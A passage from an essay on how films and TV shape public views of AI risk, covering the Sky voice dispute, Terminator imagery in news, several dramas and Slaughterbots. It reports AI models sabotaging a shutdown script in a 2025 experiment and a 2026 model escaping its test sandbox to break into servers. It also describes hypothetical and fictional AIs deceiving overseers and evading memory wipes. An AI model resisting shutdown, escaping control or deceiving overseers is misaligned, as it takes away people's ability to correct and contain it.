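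This evidence makes it very unlikely that OpenAI built Sky from recordings of Johansson. It is weaker evidence on whether anyone at the company wanted a voice like hers, because outsiders don't know what Altman may have said to colleagues in private. Johansson might have had a legal claim even if OpenAI never used her recordings. In the 1980s, Ford hired an impersonator after the singer Bette Midler refused to sing in its advertisements, and an American appeals court sided with Midler. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer consulted by the Post, thought a jury would have to decide whether people could recognise Sky as Johansson. He thought Altman's approaches to her and his one-word post weakened OpenAI's case.

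That post probably did more than the voice itself to cause the scandal over the resemblance. Some users had noticed the resemblance in September, but no comparable dispute followed. But by May the assistant had also become much more lifelike and flirtatious, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the film's title from that of the demonstration.

### What the dispute was about

The dispute was mainly about consent and likeness, which are concerns about algorithmic harm in a broad sense. Johansson linked her complaint to deepfakes and the protection of people's "own work" and "own identities", and creative workers had similar grievances about companies that trained AI on their material without asking. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that experts thought the outcome could affect trust in OpenAI and how women's consent is treated.

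Attachment, the subject of *Her*, came second. Berisha warned that a voice can convey sincerity, urgency and joy, that conversations with such a system could become addictive, and that people might form emotional bonds with it much as Theodore does. At OpenAI, Jang had worked with a film director on how ChatGPT should reply if a user asked it to be their girlfriend, and they settled on a gentle refusal in which it offered to be a cheerleader instead. But the company also wanted qualities that make an assistant both pleasant to use and easier to rely on. It had told its casting directors to look for a voice that inspires trust, and Altman wanted Johansson because she would put people at ease.

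Neither Johansson's statement nor OpenAI's replies mentioned existential risk, but it entered the news that week through two departures from the company. On 14 May Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced that he was leaving. He and Jan Leike had led the "superalignment" team, which OpenAI had set up ten months earlier to keep very advanced AI safe and in line with human intentions. Leike resigned on 17 May and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI disbanded the team.

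In Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice*, the technology journalist Casey Newton argued that the Johansson dispute and the departures from OpenAI both showed a company bent on winning at all costs, and suggested that the departures might matter more. Part of this argument now looks weaker, because Newton believed that OpenAI had used a voice as close to Johansson's as it could get, and the casting records suggest otherwise. Altman's trustworthiness, not the plot of *Her*, connected the dispute to AI safety. Leike had resigned three days before Johansson spoke out, so the film played no part in starting the story about the departures. The dispute may have drawn some readers to that story or others away from it, but nobody appears to have measured either effect.

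### Warnings taken as product ideas

By November 2025, Altman's post looked like part of a wider habit. Casey Michael Henry argued in a New York Times essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *Why Does So Much New Technology Feel Inspired by Dystopian Sci-Fi Movies?*, that the technology industry keeps building things that writers and directors had meant as warnings or jokes. Henry's examples in the excerpt include *Gattaca*, *RoboCop* and the deceptive AI lover, a stock figure that fits Ava well.

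Viewers disagree about whether *Her* is a warning. Brian David Johnson of Arizona State University, an expert Scientific American consulted in 2017, described Theodore as a man "healed by his relationship with AI" and valued the film for showing a machine that breaks up with people instead of killing them. National Public Radio, reporting on the Sky dispute, noted that the story does not end happily for Theodore.

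## The Terminator in news coverage of AI

Journalists still use *The Terminator* as shorthand for dangerous AI, so the film remains relevant even though its release in 1984 cannot explain any recent rise in attention to AI risk. They write "Skynet" or "Terminator", or choose a picture of a metal skeleton with glowing red eyes. Some people who take existential risk seriously wish they would stop, because they think the film makes a real danger look silly.

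### What happens in the films

Skynet is a computer system that a defence company builds for the American military, to remove human error and slow reactions from the country's defences. It spreads to millions of computers and becomes self-aware. According to *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis on AI in the news (Obozintsev, 2018), Skynet's creators try to deactivate it and fail, and it concludes that humanity wants to destroy it. The second film dates this to 29 August 1997. Skynet attacks Russia so that Russia will strike back at the United States, and three billion people die.

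The survivors fight on, and Skynet sends a Terminator, a killer robot that looks human, back in time to prevent the birth of their leader. Arnold Schwarzenegger plays this machine in the first film. In the second, he plays another Terminator, which people have reprogrammed to protect the leader as a boy. The later sequels, including *Terminator Genisys* in 2015, rearrange the story but keep the war between people and a network of machines.

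Skynet attacks because it has become self-aware and regards people as enemies, but researchers describe how an AI system could do great damage without being conscious or hating anyone. Suppose a company tells a very capable system to keep a trading business profitable, and the system works out that regulators are about to close the business. It could further its goal by deceiving the regulators or by copying itself to computers they do not control. Musk's 2014 example of a spam filter that kills people was a cruder version of the same idea.

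An AI can cause harm as software, without a robot body like the Terminator's. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from the closed environment where the company was testing it, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Kellman and Bahr (2026), in the Associated Press article *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, reported that 22 July had acquired the nickname "Skynet Day", though they assured readers that the Skynet of the films was not imminent.

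### How common the picture is

Nobody appears to have counted Terminator pictures across a large sample of AI news, or in the stock image libraries that supply newsrooms. Lock wrote in *The robot or the brain?* that the evidence that news articles show AI as humanoid robots or brains was anecdotal, and proposed training software to sort such pictures.

In *AI = shiny humanoid robots*, AI Myths, a project against misconceptions about AI, objects to both "ubiquitous Terminator images" and the gleaming white robots of stock photography. AIhub's *Visuals of AI in the military domain* (2024) describes pictures of humanoid robots carrying weapons, marching like soldiers or pressing nuclear buttons, some of which recall the *Terminator* films. The 25 scholars interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2020) complained more broadly that the dominant stories about AI distract people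 from what the technology can currently do.

The Royal Society's 2018 review of AI portrayals drew on a search of film subtitles but gives no count of news pictures. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of public opinion in eight countries, summarises the review as arguing that AI stories in the English-speaking West tend towards utopian or dystopian extremes, and that inaccurate stories could affect both the technology's progress and its regulation. *The Terminator* is a clear example of the dystopian extreme.

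The most careful count of AI pictures found fewer robots than the complaints suggest. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, 2025) examined 818 pictures from six German national newspapers and magazines. The pictures illustrated articles with AI in the headline or subtitle, published either in 2019 or in the year from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. People, usually those the article was about, made up 44 percent of the objects shown in the first period and 45 percent in the second. Robots fell from 16 percent to 7 percent.

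The 7 percent amounts to 67 robots in 668 pictures, so at most one picture in ten showed a robot. Of those robots, 97 percent looked human, compared with 80 percent in 2019. AI coverage grew so much that the number of robots roughly doubled even as their share fell. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have changed how journalists imagined AI, from a humanlike robot to an everyday computer program. The robots that still appeared often accompanied articles on reinforcement learning, where a picture of a robot is reasonable because the training method is common in robotics.

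The figures come from serious publications in one country, so they may not hold for tabloids, websites or television. The robots counted include friendly ones, so the share of Terminators must be smaller than the share of robots.

Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, used software to group pictures from the website AITopics. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues report that robots were the most common type in that study and became more common between 2015 and 2019. They could not judge the quality of the data, however, because the paper does not name all the news outlets or fully explain the automated coding. They also cite a comparison of two newspapers that found people in 72 percent of AI pictures in *The New York Times* and 85 percent in *China Daily*. When those pictures showed AI itself, it was typically a humanoid robot.

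Keyword counts also suggest that only a minority of AI coverage is alarming. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) found 125,567 American news articles from 2012 to 2020 that mentioned AI. Only 480 of them, fewer than four in a thousand, used the "Killer Robots" frame, which the researchers identified by terms such as "autonomous weapons", "killer robots" and "existential risk". The frame's share was highest in 2015, the year of *Terminator Genisys*, but Imbrie and colleagues connect the peak with publicity by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Their listed search terms do not include "Terminator", so an article that compared an AI to Skynet might not have been counted.

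Obozintsev did look for references to fictional AI, but in a much smaller sample of 64 items on AI, published between 2007 and 2017 by three American newspapers and the news channel CNN. She recorded references to Skynet, HAL, the Terminator and the like as a single category. Of the 64 items, 43 presented AI as social progress, 21 presented it as a technology that might run out of control, and some did both. Items that mentioned fictional AI were often among the 21. However, her figures for that group are uncertain, because she and a second coder agreed on which items belonged in it only slightly more often than expected by chance.

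Coverage of medical AI is even more favorable. *Population health AI researchers’ perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* reports that 78 of 90 newspaper articles about AI in health, most of them British, were positive.

*See Spot save lives*, a study of tweets about four-legged robots, counted 400 mentions of *The Terminator* and 1,041 of *Black Mirror*, a television series with an episode about a killer robot dog. But jokes on Twitter about a robot video are a poor guide to newspaper coverage.

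On this evidence, most AI news is not frightening and most of its pictures do not show robots. Readers may still mainly remember the Terminator, because a metal skeleton is more striking than a photograph of a manager.

### Why newsrooms use robots, and the search for alternatives

Maggie Mustaklem, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, explained the habit in an interview for the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?* Most journalists rely on stock libraries, where they find blue brains, glowing code and cyborgs. Writers don't usually help choose the final picture for their articles, and newsrooms have little time or money to commission a better one. Mustaklem found much the same style in late-1990s graphics from AI laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Using image generators doesn't avoid the problem, because they were trained on the same pictures.

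Better Images of AI, a London-based non-profit, commissions artists to draw AI in other ways and lets anyone use the images for free. Mustaklem thought *The Guardian* sometimes used them, but she found none that suited a healthcare client of hers. She advises writers to identify the kind of AI their article covers, then give whoever picks the picture a few specific keywords.

### The argument that the picture trivializes the risk

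The trivialization argument starts from the claim that the Terminator misrepresents the risk from AI. It holds that readers who see the film's robot beside an article about AI come to see the danger as fictional, like the film's time travel, and that people can then dismiss the danger just by mentioning the film.

The first claim is largely right. The Terminator is most memorable for its hatred, consciousness and robot body, and the danger requires none of them. The comparison also gets attached to events that have little to do with loss of control. *AI poised at threshold of 'Terminator' moment* (Bhattacharya, 2026), an article for the Indian news agency IANS, opened with a viral video of a dancing robot hitting a boy across the face. Such a robot is dangerous in the same way as a badly guarded factory machine, which can injure someone without having any aim of its own. Mustaklem's simpler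 objection to robot pictures is that nobody would illustrate an article about apples with a pear.

It is less certain whether references to *The Terminator* in the news lead readers to treat the whole danger as fiction. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT came out and half after. None was studying a technical subject, and 45 did not like science fiction. When asked to imagine a very bad future with AI, many thought first of *The Terminator*. About a third of the students used a film as shorthand, assuming the interviewer would understand.

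As the argument would predict, the students interviewed seldom meant *The Terminator* as a forecast, but they tended to think that milder versions of the problems in such films could be real. A student can find Skynet ridiculous and still come away thinking that people might lose control of a machine. Interviews cannot establish whether the film made these students more or less worried than they would otherwise have been; that would take experiments.

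Critics mention *The Terminator* by name. The Patriot Post's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (14 September 2026), an opinion piece on an American conservative site, grants that science fiction can be prescient but says "we are not living in the plot of The Terminator". *Apocalypse Delayed*, a chapter in an open textbook, describes an event at the California Institute of Technology where faculty members discussed AI films and called the *Terminator* series "sensationalist".

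Both remarks are fair comments on the films, but they are not evidence about existential risk from AI, because the case for that risk does not rest on the films. They could still persuade readers who have never encountered another account of the danger, and the argument is strongest for those readers.

But a writer can also reject the film to make the warning more credible. On 4 October, the Serbian site Telegraf published *AI možda neće uništiti čovečanstvo kao u "Terminatoru"* ("AI might not destroy humanity as in *The Terminator*"; Momčilović, 2026), which lists ten scenarios that experts fear, from loss of control to nuclear war. The Patriot Post and Telegraf made nearly the same comparison three weeks apart. Counting headlines that mention the Terminator would therefore reveal little about how many of them play down the danger.

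People who worry mainly about algorithmic harm have a different complaint. In *The Skynet Fallacy*, the newsletter writer onepercentrule argues that audiences wait for a "Skynet moment" while a biased model refuses them a mortgage. He or she argues that films have taught people to expect a villain and an off switch, and a lending system has neither. On this view, people take a machine uprising too seriously, whereas the trivialization argument holds that they do not take it seriously enough. Both effects could occur in different readers, but they would need different remedies, because replacing the Terminator with an accurate picture of existential risk would not help someone who was wrongly refused a mortgage.

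### Why some people use it anyway

People usually defend references to the Terminator by saying that everybody recognises it. In a 2016 CBS News survey cited by *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, only 19 percent of respondents had not seen any of several AI films, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. A reporter who writes "Skynet" can skip a paragraph of explanation, as the Budapest students did. Musk's defender on LessWrong made much the same argument in 2014.

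Officials have also used the Terminator to discuss AI. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the American military, used the phrase "the Terminator conundrum" for the possibility that machines would become able to make life-or-death decisions before people had agreed on the rules. His label made a dry problem of military law about autonomous weapons easy to remember.

The film also gets something important right in having Skynet turn on people when they try to switch it off. Researchers have long worried that a real system might resist shutdown. A system that has stopped running cannot finish its task, so one that can plan has a reason to keep running, whatever its task and even if it has no fear of death. Stuart Russell's well-known example is a robot told to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if it has been switched off.

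There is some experimental support for the worry that AI systems might resist being shut down. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave several AI models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script might shut down their computer before they finished. Some of OpenAI's models sabotaged the script so that they could continue, in a few runs even after being told to allow the shutdown. Palisade suspected that training had rewarded them more for getting round obstacles than for following instructions. Their behaviour resembles Skynet's first act of disobedience more than people who dismiss the film usually allow, though it is far from starting a nuclear war. The plot of *The Terminator* is therefore a better guide to this research than the familiar picture of Schwarzenegger's robot, which doesn't show that disobedience.

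James Cameron, who directed the first two films, now uses them as a warning. In 2023 he told the Canadian broadcaster CTV that he considered the weaponization of AI the biggest danger, because people would have no way to de-escalate. In a 2024 video he said "the Skynet problem" was real. Kellman and Bahr began their article on Skynet Day by conceding that Cameron "did warn us", but later doubted that he had originally meant the film as a warning, since the idea reportedly came from a dream he had during a fever.

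The break-in at Hugging Face was later nicknamed Skynet Day, a good example of how an old film can return to the news. The head of an Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities called the break-in the first true AI safety incident. The nickname may have helped the story reach people who would have skipped an article about stolen credentials, but the incident was alarming enough to have made headlines without it.

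On 20 September, Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026) discussed the long history of killer AI in cinema on *Cineplexity*, a National Public Radio programme, under a headline that said the AI apocalypse felt "closer than ever".

Nesterenko (2026) wrote in *Пророцтво «Термінатора»* ("The Prophecy of *The Terminator*"), published on a Ukrainian television channel's website on 6 October, that Cameron's film had been a stern warning and that its scenario was rapidly coming true. The article used the film to introduce a call by Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak to halt the development of powerful AI. It also quoted a speaker as saying that AI was only an assistant and would become a new Terminator if people programmed it to believe that humans are evil. The article thus combined a serious call for caution with the mistake that critics of the Terminator image complain about, because researchers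 fear that a system could become dangerous without anyone programming it to hate people.

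## Television dramas about artificial minds, from Person of Interest to Pantheon

Journalists still use *The Terminator* to illustrate dangerous AI, although there have since been many more hours of television than of film about artificial minds. The five dramas below, which released new episodes between 2011 and 2025, all had large or devoted audiences. Yet there is little record of scientists or politicians using any of them to discuss AI risk, and when one made the news, it was usually for another reason.

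| Series | New episodes | Artificial minds | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Person of Interest* (CBS) | 2011–2016 | A surveillance system that predicts violence, and later a rival system | About 16 million an episode in 2012–13 |
| *Humans* (Channel 4 and AMC) | 2015–2018 | Household androids, a few of them conscious | About 6 million for the first British episode |
| *Westworld* (HBO) | 2016–2022 | Androids in a theme park | About 12 million an episode in the first season |
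| *Black Mirror* (Channel 4, then Netflix) | 2011–2014, and on Netflix 2016–2025 | Different in each episode | 31 million Netflix views for the 2025 season |
| *Pantheon* (AMC+, later Netflix) | 2022–2023 | Copies of human minds running on computers | AMC announced no figure |

The audience figures are hard to compare. HBO's number for *Westworld* combines repeats, recordings and streaming. The *Black Mirror* number comes from Netflix's *What We Watched the First Half of 2025*, where a "view" is total viewing time divided by running time. Its 31 million views could therefore come from many more people who each watched one or two episodes.

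### The Machine and its rival

*Person of Interest* grew out of Jonathan Nolan's work on Batman. In *The Dark Knight*, which Nolan co-wrote, Batman hunts the Joker by turning the city's mobile phones into a surveillance network. According to Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan’s ‘Person of Interest’ predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025), Nolan realised that such a network would need AI to make sense of the data, but the Batman films had no room for the idea. He built a crime series around it. In most episodes the characters solve one crime, while a longer story about the AI develops gradually.

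In *Person of Interest*, Harold Finch, a reclusive programmer, builds a system called the Machine for the American government after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It monitors camera footage, phone calls and emails to predict terrorist attacks. It also predicts ordinary murders, which the government considers irrelevant. Finch and John Reese, a former CIA officer, try to prevent these murders.

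Finch is afraid of the AI he built. Flashbacks in the fourth season show early versions lying to him and trying to escape, and he destroys them one after another. He teaches the version he keeps to value people, but he also restricts it. Nobody can search the Machine's data. It identifies a person only by a Social Security number, without revealing whether that person is about to kill or be killed. Every midnight it has to delete its memory, because Finch wants it to remain a tool.

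Near the end of the second season, Finch learns that the Machine has found a way around the deletion. It has invented a businessman and set up a company in his name, where employees type pages of code without knowing what they mean. The pages are the Machine's memories, which it prints before midnight and the typists enter again the next day. The Machine has obeyed the wording of Finch's order but defeated its purpose, much like the spam filter in Musk's example. A film could use the typists as a twist, but in the series the discovery comes after viewers have relied on the Machine to be right for almost two years of weekly episodes, so they have to reconsider how well Finch ever controlled it.

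The rival system, Samaritan, has none of the restrictions Finch put on the Machine. It keeps its memory and tells its operators whatever they want to know. In the third season the Machine sends Finch's team the number of a congressman whose support would allow Samaritan to start work, and they gradually realize that it wants them to kill him. Finch refuses, and Samaritan goes online. It asks John Greer, who controls it, for orders, and he invites it to give them instead. Over the next season Samaritan fixes an election, has people killed because it judges them disruptive, and almost destroys the Machine.

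In *Person of Interest*, Finch's restrictions protect people from the Machine but leave it too weak to protect them from Samaritan. This is an argument about competition between developers. If a careful developer holds a system back and a careless one doesn't, the careless developer's system may end up in charge. Finch keeps defending his limits while friends die for them. In the last season he abandons them and releases a virus meant to destroy both systems. Samaritan is gone by the end, and Reese dies so that a copy of the Machine can survive.

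The series is less helpful on how to make such a system safe. The Machine turns out to be trustworthy because Finch taught it to care about people. The writers never explain how he did that in a way a real developer could copy, and researchers do not yet have a reliable method either.

With 103 episodes of about 43 minutes, *Person of Interest* runs for nearly 74 hours, long enough for a character to hold a position on AI, suffer for it and change his mind. A series can also change how it portrays its machine. According to Gizmodo, Nolan and his fellow producer Greg Plageman at first avoided calling the Machine a character and treated it as a futuristic version of existing government surveillance. By the third season, it was speaking through a human agent. Weekly episodes are also closer than a single film to the long exposure that cultivation theory describes.

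A film has an advantage over a series because a newspaper columnist can watch all of it in one evening. Anyone citing Samaritan from *Person of Interest* in a 2015 article would have had to explain who Finch was, what the Machine did and why there were two systems.

### What the Snowden disclosures changed

Edward Snowden's leaks from the National Security Agency (NSA) began to appear in newspapers in June 2013. They revealed PRISM, a programme that collected internet users' data from large American technology companies. The Associated Press (2014) reported that some observers had called *Person of Interest* far-fetched when it started. After the leaks, Nolan told television reporters that the disclosures had "validated our decision to wear tinfoil hats."

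*Person of Interest* had even anticipated a whistleblower like Edward Snowden. GeekWire pointed to the May 2012 episode "No Good Deed", in which the government goes after an NSA employee trying to expose illegal mass surveillance. Plageman recalled that interviewers used to ask about the show's science fiction, and that after Snowden he and Nolan were suddenly talking to CNN and Smithsonian. Truthdig's *This TV Show Predicted NSA Surveillance Right Down to the Edward Snowden* joked that the writers must have great powers of prediction or a surveillance operation of their own.

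Jonathan Nolan, the creator of *Person of Interest*, said in Time's *The Real Government Data-Mining Program Behind the Machine on Person of Interest* that he had drawn on Shane Harris's 2011 book *The Watchers*, a history of American surveillance, and had consulted former NSA and CIA employees. He told World Screen in its *Exclusive Interview* that the prototype for the Machine, the show's surveillance system, was Total Information Awareness, a government data-mining project begun after the 2001 attacks. BuddyTV's *Person of Interest Interview* noted that the real surveillance, as far as anyone then knew, was less invasive than the Machine's.

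The series drew this attention between seasons. The second had ended on 9 May, four weeks before the first disclosures, and the third began on 24 September. Hertz, in *Person of Interest's interest in the person*, found it odd that the show had been "hot" all summer without a new episode. The news about the NSA, rather than a release, had given journalists a reason to write about the series, which is the reverse of a film giving them a reason to write about AI.

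The attention also went to surveillance, which is closer to algorithmic harm than to existential risk. Smithsonian magazine's *How TV's "Person of Interest" Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society* called the Machine an "all-seeing artificial intelligence", but its headline reflected the greater interest in surveillance in 2013. The series was moving towards a story about two AIs fighting over who would run the world, but some critics still saw the politics first. Gizmodo observed that when an activist in the third season discovers that the government has a system that watches everyone, his objection is to authoritarianism and has nothing to do with AI.

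In 2014 Nolan told BuzzFeed he was "pretty confident" that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, would emerge within ten years. Semafor says this sounded bizarre to most people then, and calls the interest that followed Snowden a "blip".

### Androids that deserve better

*Humans*, a British-American remake of a Swedish series, is set in a Britain much like the present one, except that families can buy humanlike robots called synths. The Hawkins family buys one to do the housework. She turns out to be one of a handful of conscious synths, with her personality hidden under ordinary factory software. The teenage daughter no longer sees the point of studying medicine, because a synth could learn the job long before she qualified. At the end of the second series every synth becomes conscious at once, and many people die in the accidents that follow. The third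 series is mainly about how badly people treat the synths afterwards.

Channel 4 promoted the first series of *Humans* with advertisements for a fictional manufacturer, Persona Synthetics, and a shopfront in central London. The campaign invited people to wonder whether they would want a synth at home, but there is no sign that it led to a discussion of AI risk. The opening episode drew the channel's largest audience for an original drama in more than twenty years, though most of the audience had gone by the third series.

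*Westworld*, which Nolan created with his wife, Lisa Joy, is harsher. Visitors pay to enter a theme park where they can kill and rape androids called hosts. Technicians repair the hosts and erase their memories. The park's founder gives the hosts small gestures called "reveries", which are tied to the supposedly erased memories, and some hosts begin to remember. They become conscious and eventually rebel, and by then many viewers sympathize with them.

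Semafor reports that Sam Altman, who had co-founded OpenAI the year before, was among the Silicon Valley figures at the San Francisco premiere of *Westworld*. Nolan said that people working in AI had told him they were basing some of their ideas about memory on the reveries, and that he did not know whether to be alarmed or flattered. He named no laboratory, and nobody has confirmed his account. If he is right, these developers took a design idea from the feature that makes the hosts uncontrollable, much as Altman took one from the voice in *Her*.

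The third season, in 2020, comes closer to harms that already exist. An AI called Rehoboam predicts the course of everyone's life, and employers and lenders act on its predictions. A construction worker named Caleb can't get a better job because the system expects him to kill himself, which makes him a poor investment. This is an almost textbook case of algorithmic harm, but it is hard to find officials or campaigners who used it as an example. The season aired in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, which dominated the news.

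In a 2024 interview that Semafor quotes, Nolan said he was afraid of people misusing AI or being misled by it, above all through social media. He said he was not afraid of Evan Rachel Wood, who plays the leading android host in his series, "as a robot".

### *Black Mirror* as a label

*Black Mirror* tells a new story in each episode, usually about a technology that gives people what they asked for but makes them miserable. Only some of the stories are about AI. In "Be Right Back", from 2013, a widow buys a chatbot trained on her dead partner's messages, and later an android copy of him. In "Metalhead", from 2017, a robot dog hunts a woman across a moor. In "Plaything", from April 2025, a man has spent decades caring for digital creatures that may be planning to take over.

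The title *Black Mirror* became a common term for any unsettling gadget. In the study mentioned earlier of tweets about four-legged robots, people named the show more than twice as often as *The Terminator*. Eugenia Kuyda knew the episode "Be Right Back" when she made a chatbot in 2016 from the messages of a friend who had died. She went on to launch Replika, an app that offers people an artificial companion.

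The label "*Black Mirror*" is too broad to convey much about AI risk. Someone who calls a robot dog "very *Black Mirror*" may mean that it could kill people, that the police might abuse it, or only that it moves in a creepy way. A listener who hears "Skynet" can at least tell that the speaker has loss of control in mind.

### *Pantheon* and its fans in AI companies

*Pantheon* is an animated series based on short stories by Ken Liu, a former software engineer. A technology company, Logorhythms, learns to scan a person's brain and run the mind as a program, which the show calls an uploaded intelligence. The process kills the body. At first the company switches on only the analytical parts of the minds and regularly wipes their memories, so that they keep working without knowing what has happened to them. One of them, David Kim, contacts his wife and daughter, and the secret becomes known.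 The uploaded can copy themselves, think much faster than living people and take over nuclear weapons, and governments race to build their own.

*Pantheon* was poorly distributed at first. It premiered on AMC+, a small streaming service, on 1 September 2022. Freethink's *Pantheon creator Craig Silverstein on uploading our brains to the internet* explains that AMC then cancelled the show and took a tax write-off on its finished second season. That season came out in October 2023, but only on Amazon's service in Australia and New Zealand. Netflix picked up the show in November 2024. A student reviewer, writing in The Observer's *‘Pantheon’* (2025), had never heard of it before then and called it one of the year's most impactful series.

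One group did see *Pantheon* early on as a story about existential risk. In October 2022, *AMC's animated series "Pantheon" is relevant to our interests* (ben.smith, 2022) recommended it to people who worry about a fast take-off, in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming abilities too quickly for anyone to react. The post suggested popularising the show to "prime people out there" for that danger. A copy of the post on one forum shows a score of only nine. On LessWrong, one reply noted that the characters use the terms "take-off" and "alignment", and another came from someone in Britain who could not watch the show because AMC+ was unavailable there.

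The claim that *Pantheon* later gained a following inside AI companies rests on only two named fans. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, mentioned it in July 2025 when a podcast host asked for a favourite recent film or series. The episode's page, Lenny's Newsletter's *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*, links to the show. On 3 August Altman wrote on X that "pantheon is such a good show!", in a post that Geekflare's *Sam Altman Is Already Using GPT-5, Launch Seems Imminent* reproduced.

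Other writers made larger claims about *Pantheon*'s appeal. Digital Watch's *Altman shares first glimpse of GPT-5 via Pantheon screenshot* called the series a "cult tech favourite". Blaze Media's opinion piece *Sam Altman loves this TV show* said it had "favored status among Silicon Valley types", but named no admirer except Altman. By May 2026, the podcast notes for ChinaTalk's *Ken Liu on AI, Daoism, and Freedom* (2026) described it as Altman's favourite show, which goes further than his post did. The series may well be popular with people who build AI, since many of them like science fiction and its writers know how programmers talk. But the evidence comes from only two executives at rival companies, and nobody seems to have asked their staff.

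Neither Mann nor Altman used *Pantheon* to warn anyone. According to the transcript in *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, Mann was interested in the moral position of uploaded minds. When he recommended something on the dangers of AI in the same interview, he chose a book, Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*. Altman's post got into the news because he followed it with a screenshot of GPT-5, OpenAI's next model, recommending the show. This was the only time *Pantheon* made technology headlines, and the coverage served as advance publicity for the model. Tom's Guide's *Sam Altman just teased GPT-5 with one question* (2025) treated the screenshot as a glimpse of GPT-5, which OpenAI released four days later.

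### Why the series left so little trace

One explanation for the lack of a common conversation about these dramas is that their audiences were too scattered over many years and several services. This fits *Pantheon*, which British fans had no legal way to watch in the autumn of 2022, but not *Person of Interest*, whose viewers mostly watched the same episode in the same week on one network. It was the fifth most watched show in America in the 2012–13 season, when an ordinary episode reached more than five times as many people as bought American cinema tickets for *Transcendence* over its whole run.

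*Person of Interest* had millions of viewers, but perhaps too few who wrote newspaper columns for it to become a standard reference in warnings about AI. Semafor contrasts its CBS audience with the "coastal media types" who were watching other things, and remarks that the show never got much critical recognition. *Westworld*, however, had plenty of viewers who wrote columns, and many people from Silicon Valley attended its premiere, yet it did not become a standard reference either.

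Another explanation is that the series are about consciousness and cruelty, so they encourage viewers to pity the machines instead of fearing them. *Humans* and *Westworld* fit this well. *Pantheon*'s creator, Craig Silverstein, told Freethink that he prefers stories that "don't simply predict disaster". In AWN's *‘Pantheon’ Proves Animation Belongs Right Alongside Live-Action Drama*, he stressed that he was looking at uploaded minds through a family. Erasing a machine's memory shows how much framing matters. Finch does it in *Person of Interest* as a safety measure, while the technicians in *Westworld* and the managers in *Pantheon* do it to keep their victims at work. Only Finch's version invites viewers to think about controlling AI.

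Yet people can sympathise with a machine and still use its story as a warning. Alex Garland was on Ava's side in *Ex Machina*, and Stuart Russell still chose the film for what it conveys about control. The public also may not separate the subjects as neatly as experts do. *Visions of AI in Popular Culture* (Bieńko, Cegliński and colleagues, 2023) draws on a polling firm's interviews with 1,008 Poles in May 2023. Their main fears, as SWPS University summarises them, were that AI could take human form (48 percent), become independent of people (47 percent) or form close relationships with them (45 percent). The first and last of these come close to describing *Humans*, although the percentages don't show whether screen androids influenced them. *Person of Interest*, the most popular of the dramas on American television, spent its last two seasons on an AI that had escaped human control.

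The lack of a single release date seems a more promising explanation. A film has one well-known opening date, while a series returns every year and may not reach the episode that bears on AI risk until the middle of a season. In *Person of Interest*, Samaritan went online in the episode of 13 May 2014, twelve days after The Independent printed the article by Hawking and his colleagues. The following month Musk, whom Nolan says he consulted, cited *The Terminator* on CNBC as an example of dangerous AI. An editor who wanted to use the series that spring would have had no premiere to attach the story to, and the season was over.

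But *Black Mirror* and *Person of Interest* weaken this explanation. Netflix releases each season of *Black Mirror* all at once, on a date it announces well ahead, yet new seasons have not regularly prompted articles about AI risk, perhaps because each one contains half a dozen unrelated stories. *Person of Interest* got its widest coverage during a summer when it was off the air.

In the summer of 2013, journalists turned to *Person of Interest* because PRISM looked like the Machine, and they could explain it by pointing to a programme many readers already knew. The series seems to have lacked a similar event for Samaritan, since nothing in the real world looked much like it before the finale in June 2016. A film can draw attention without such an event because its own opening is one, but a series mostly has to wait for something relevant to happen.

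Semafor reported in May 2025 that the AI boom had given *Person of Interest* a new "moment" about a decade on, and Nolan said people now talked to him about the show more than almost anything else he had made. The series may have prepared some of its viewers to take AI seriously before then, but nobody appears to have surveyed them. The recorded interest in the show followed outside events, first the Snowden disclosures and then the AI boom.

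## Slaughterbots: a short film made to influence arms talks

*Slaughterbots*, a film of about eight minutes, is the clearest case of people commissioning fiction about AI to change policy. Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, which had published the open letter of January 2015, wanted governments to ban autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. They timed the film for United Nations talks on these weapons in Geneva. They released it on 12 November 2017, according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), a notice from Russell's research centre, and showed it at the talks that month.

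### A sales pitch and a massacre

The film opens with a product launch, where the head of an arms company shows an audience a palm-sized drone. It carries three grams of explosive, recognises a face and dives into a mannequin's forehead with a sound that Longreads compares to a gunshot. Brimelow's *The short film 'Slaughterbots' depicts a dystopian future of killer drones* quotes the sales pitch: "Nuclear is obsolete." Buyers need only describe their enemy, release the swarm "and rest easy". The executive says a $25 million order would kill half a city.

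In the second storyline, unidentified attackers get the drones and use them to kill members of the United States Congress and then student activists at universities in several countries. Russell then appears as himself for about forty seconds. He tells viewers that the film shows what would result from combining and shrinking existing technologies, and appeals to them to help stop machines from choosing whom to kill.

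The drones in *Slaughterbots* stay under their owners' control, and the danger is that people use them for mass murder. This differs from both a loss of control to AI and the kind of harm a biased lending system does.

### Why Russell turned to film

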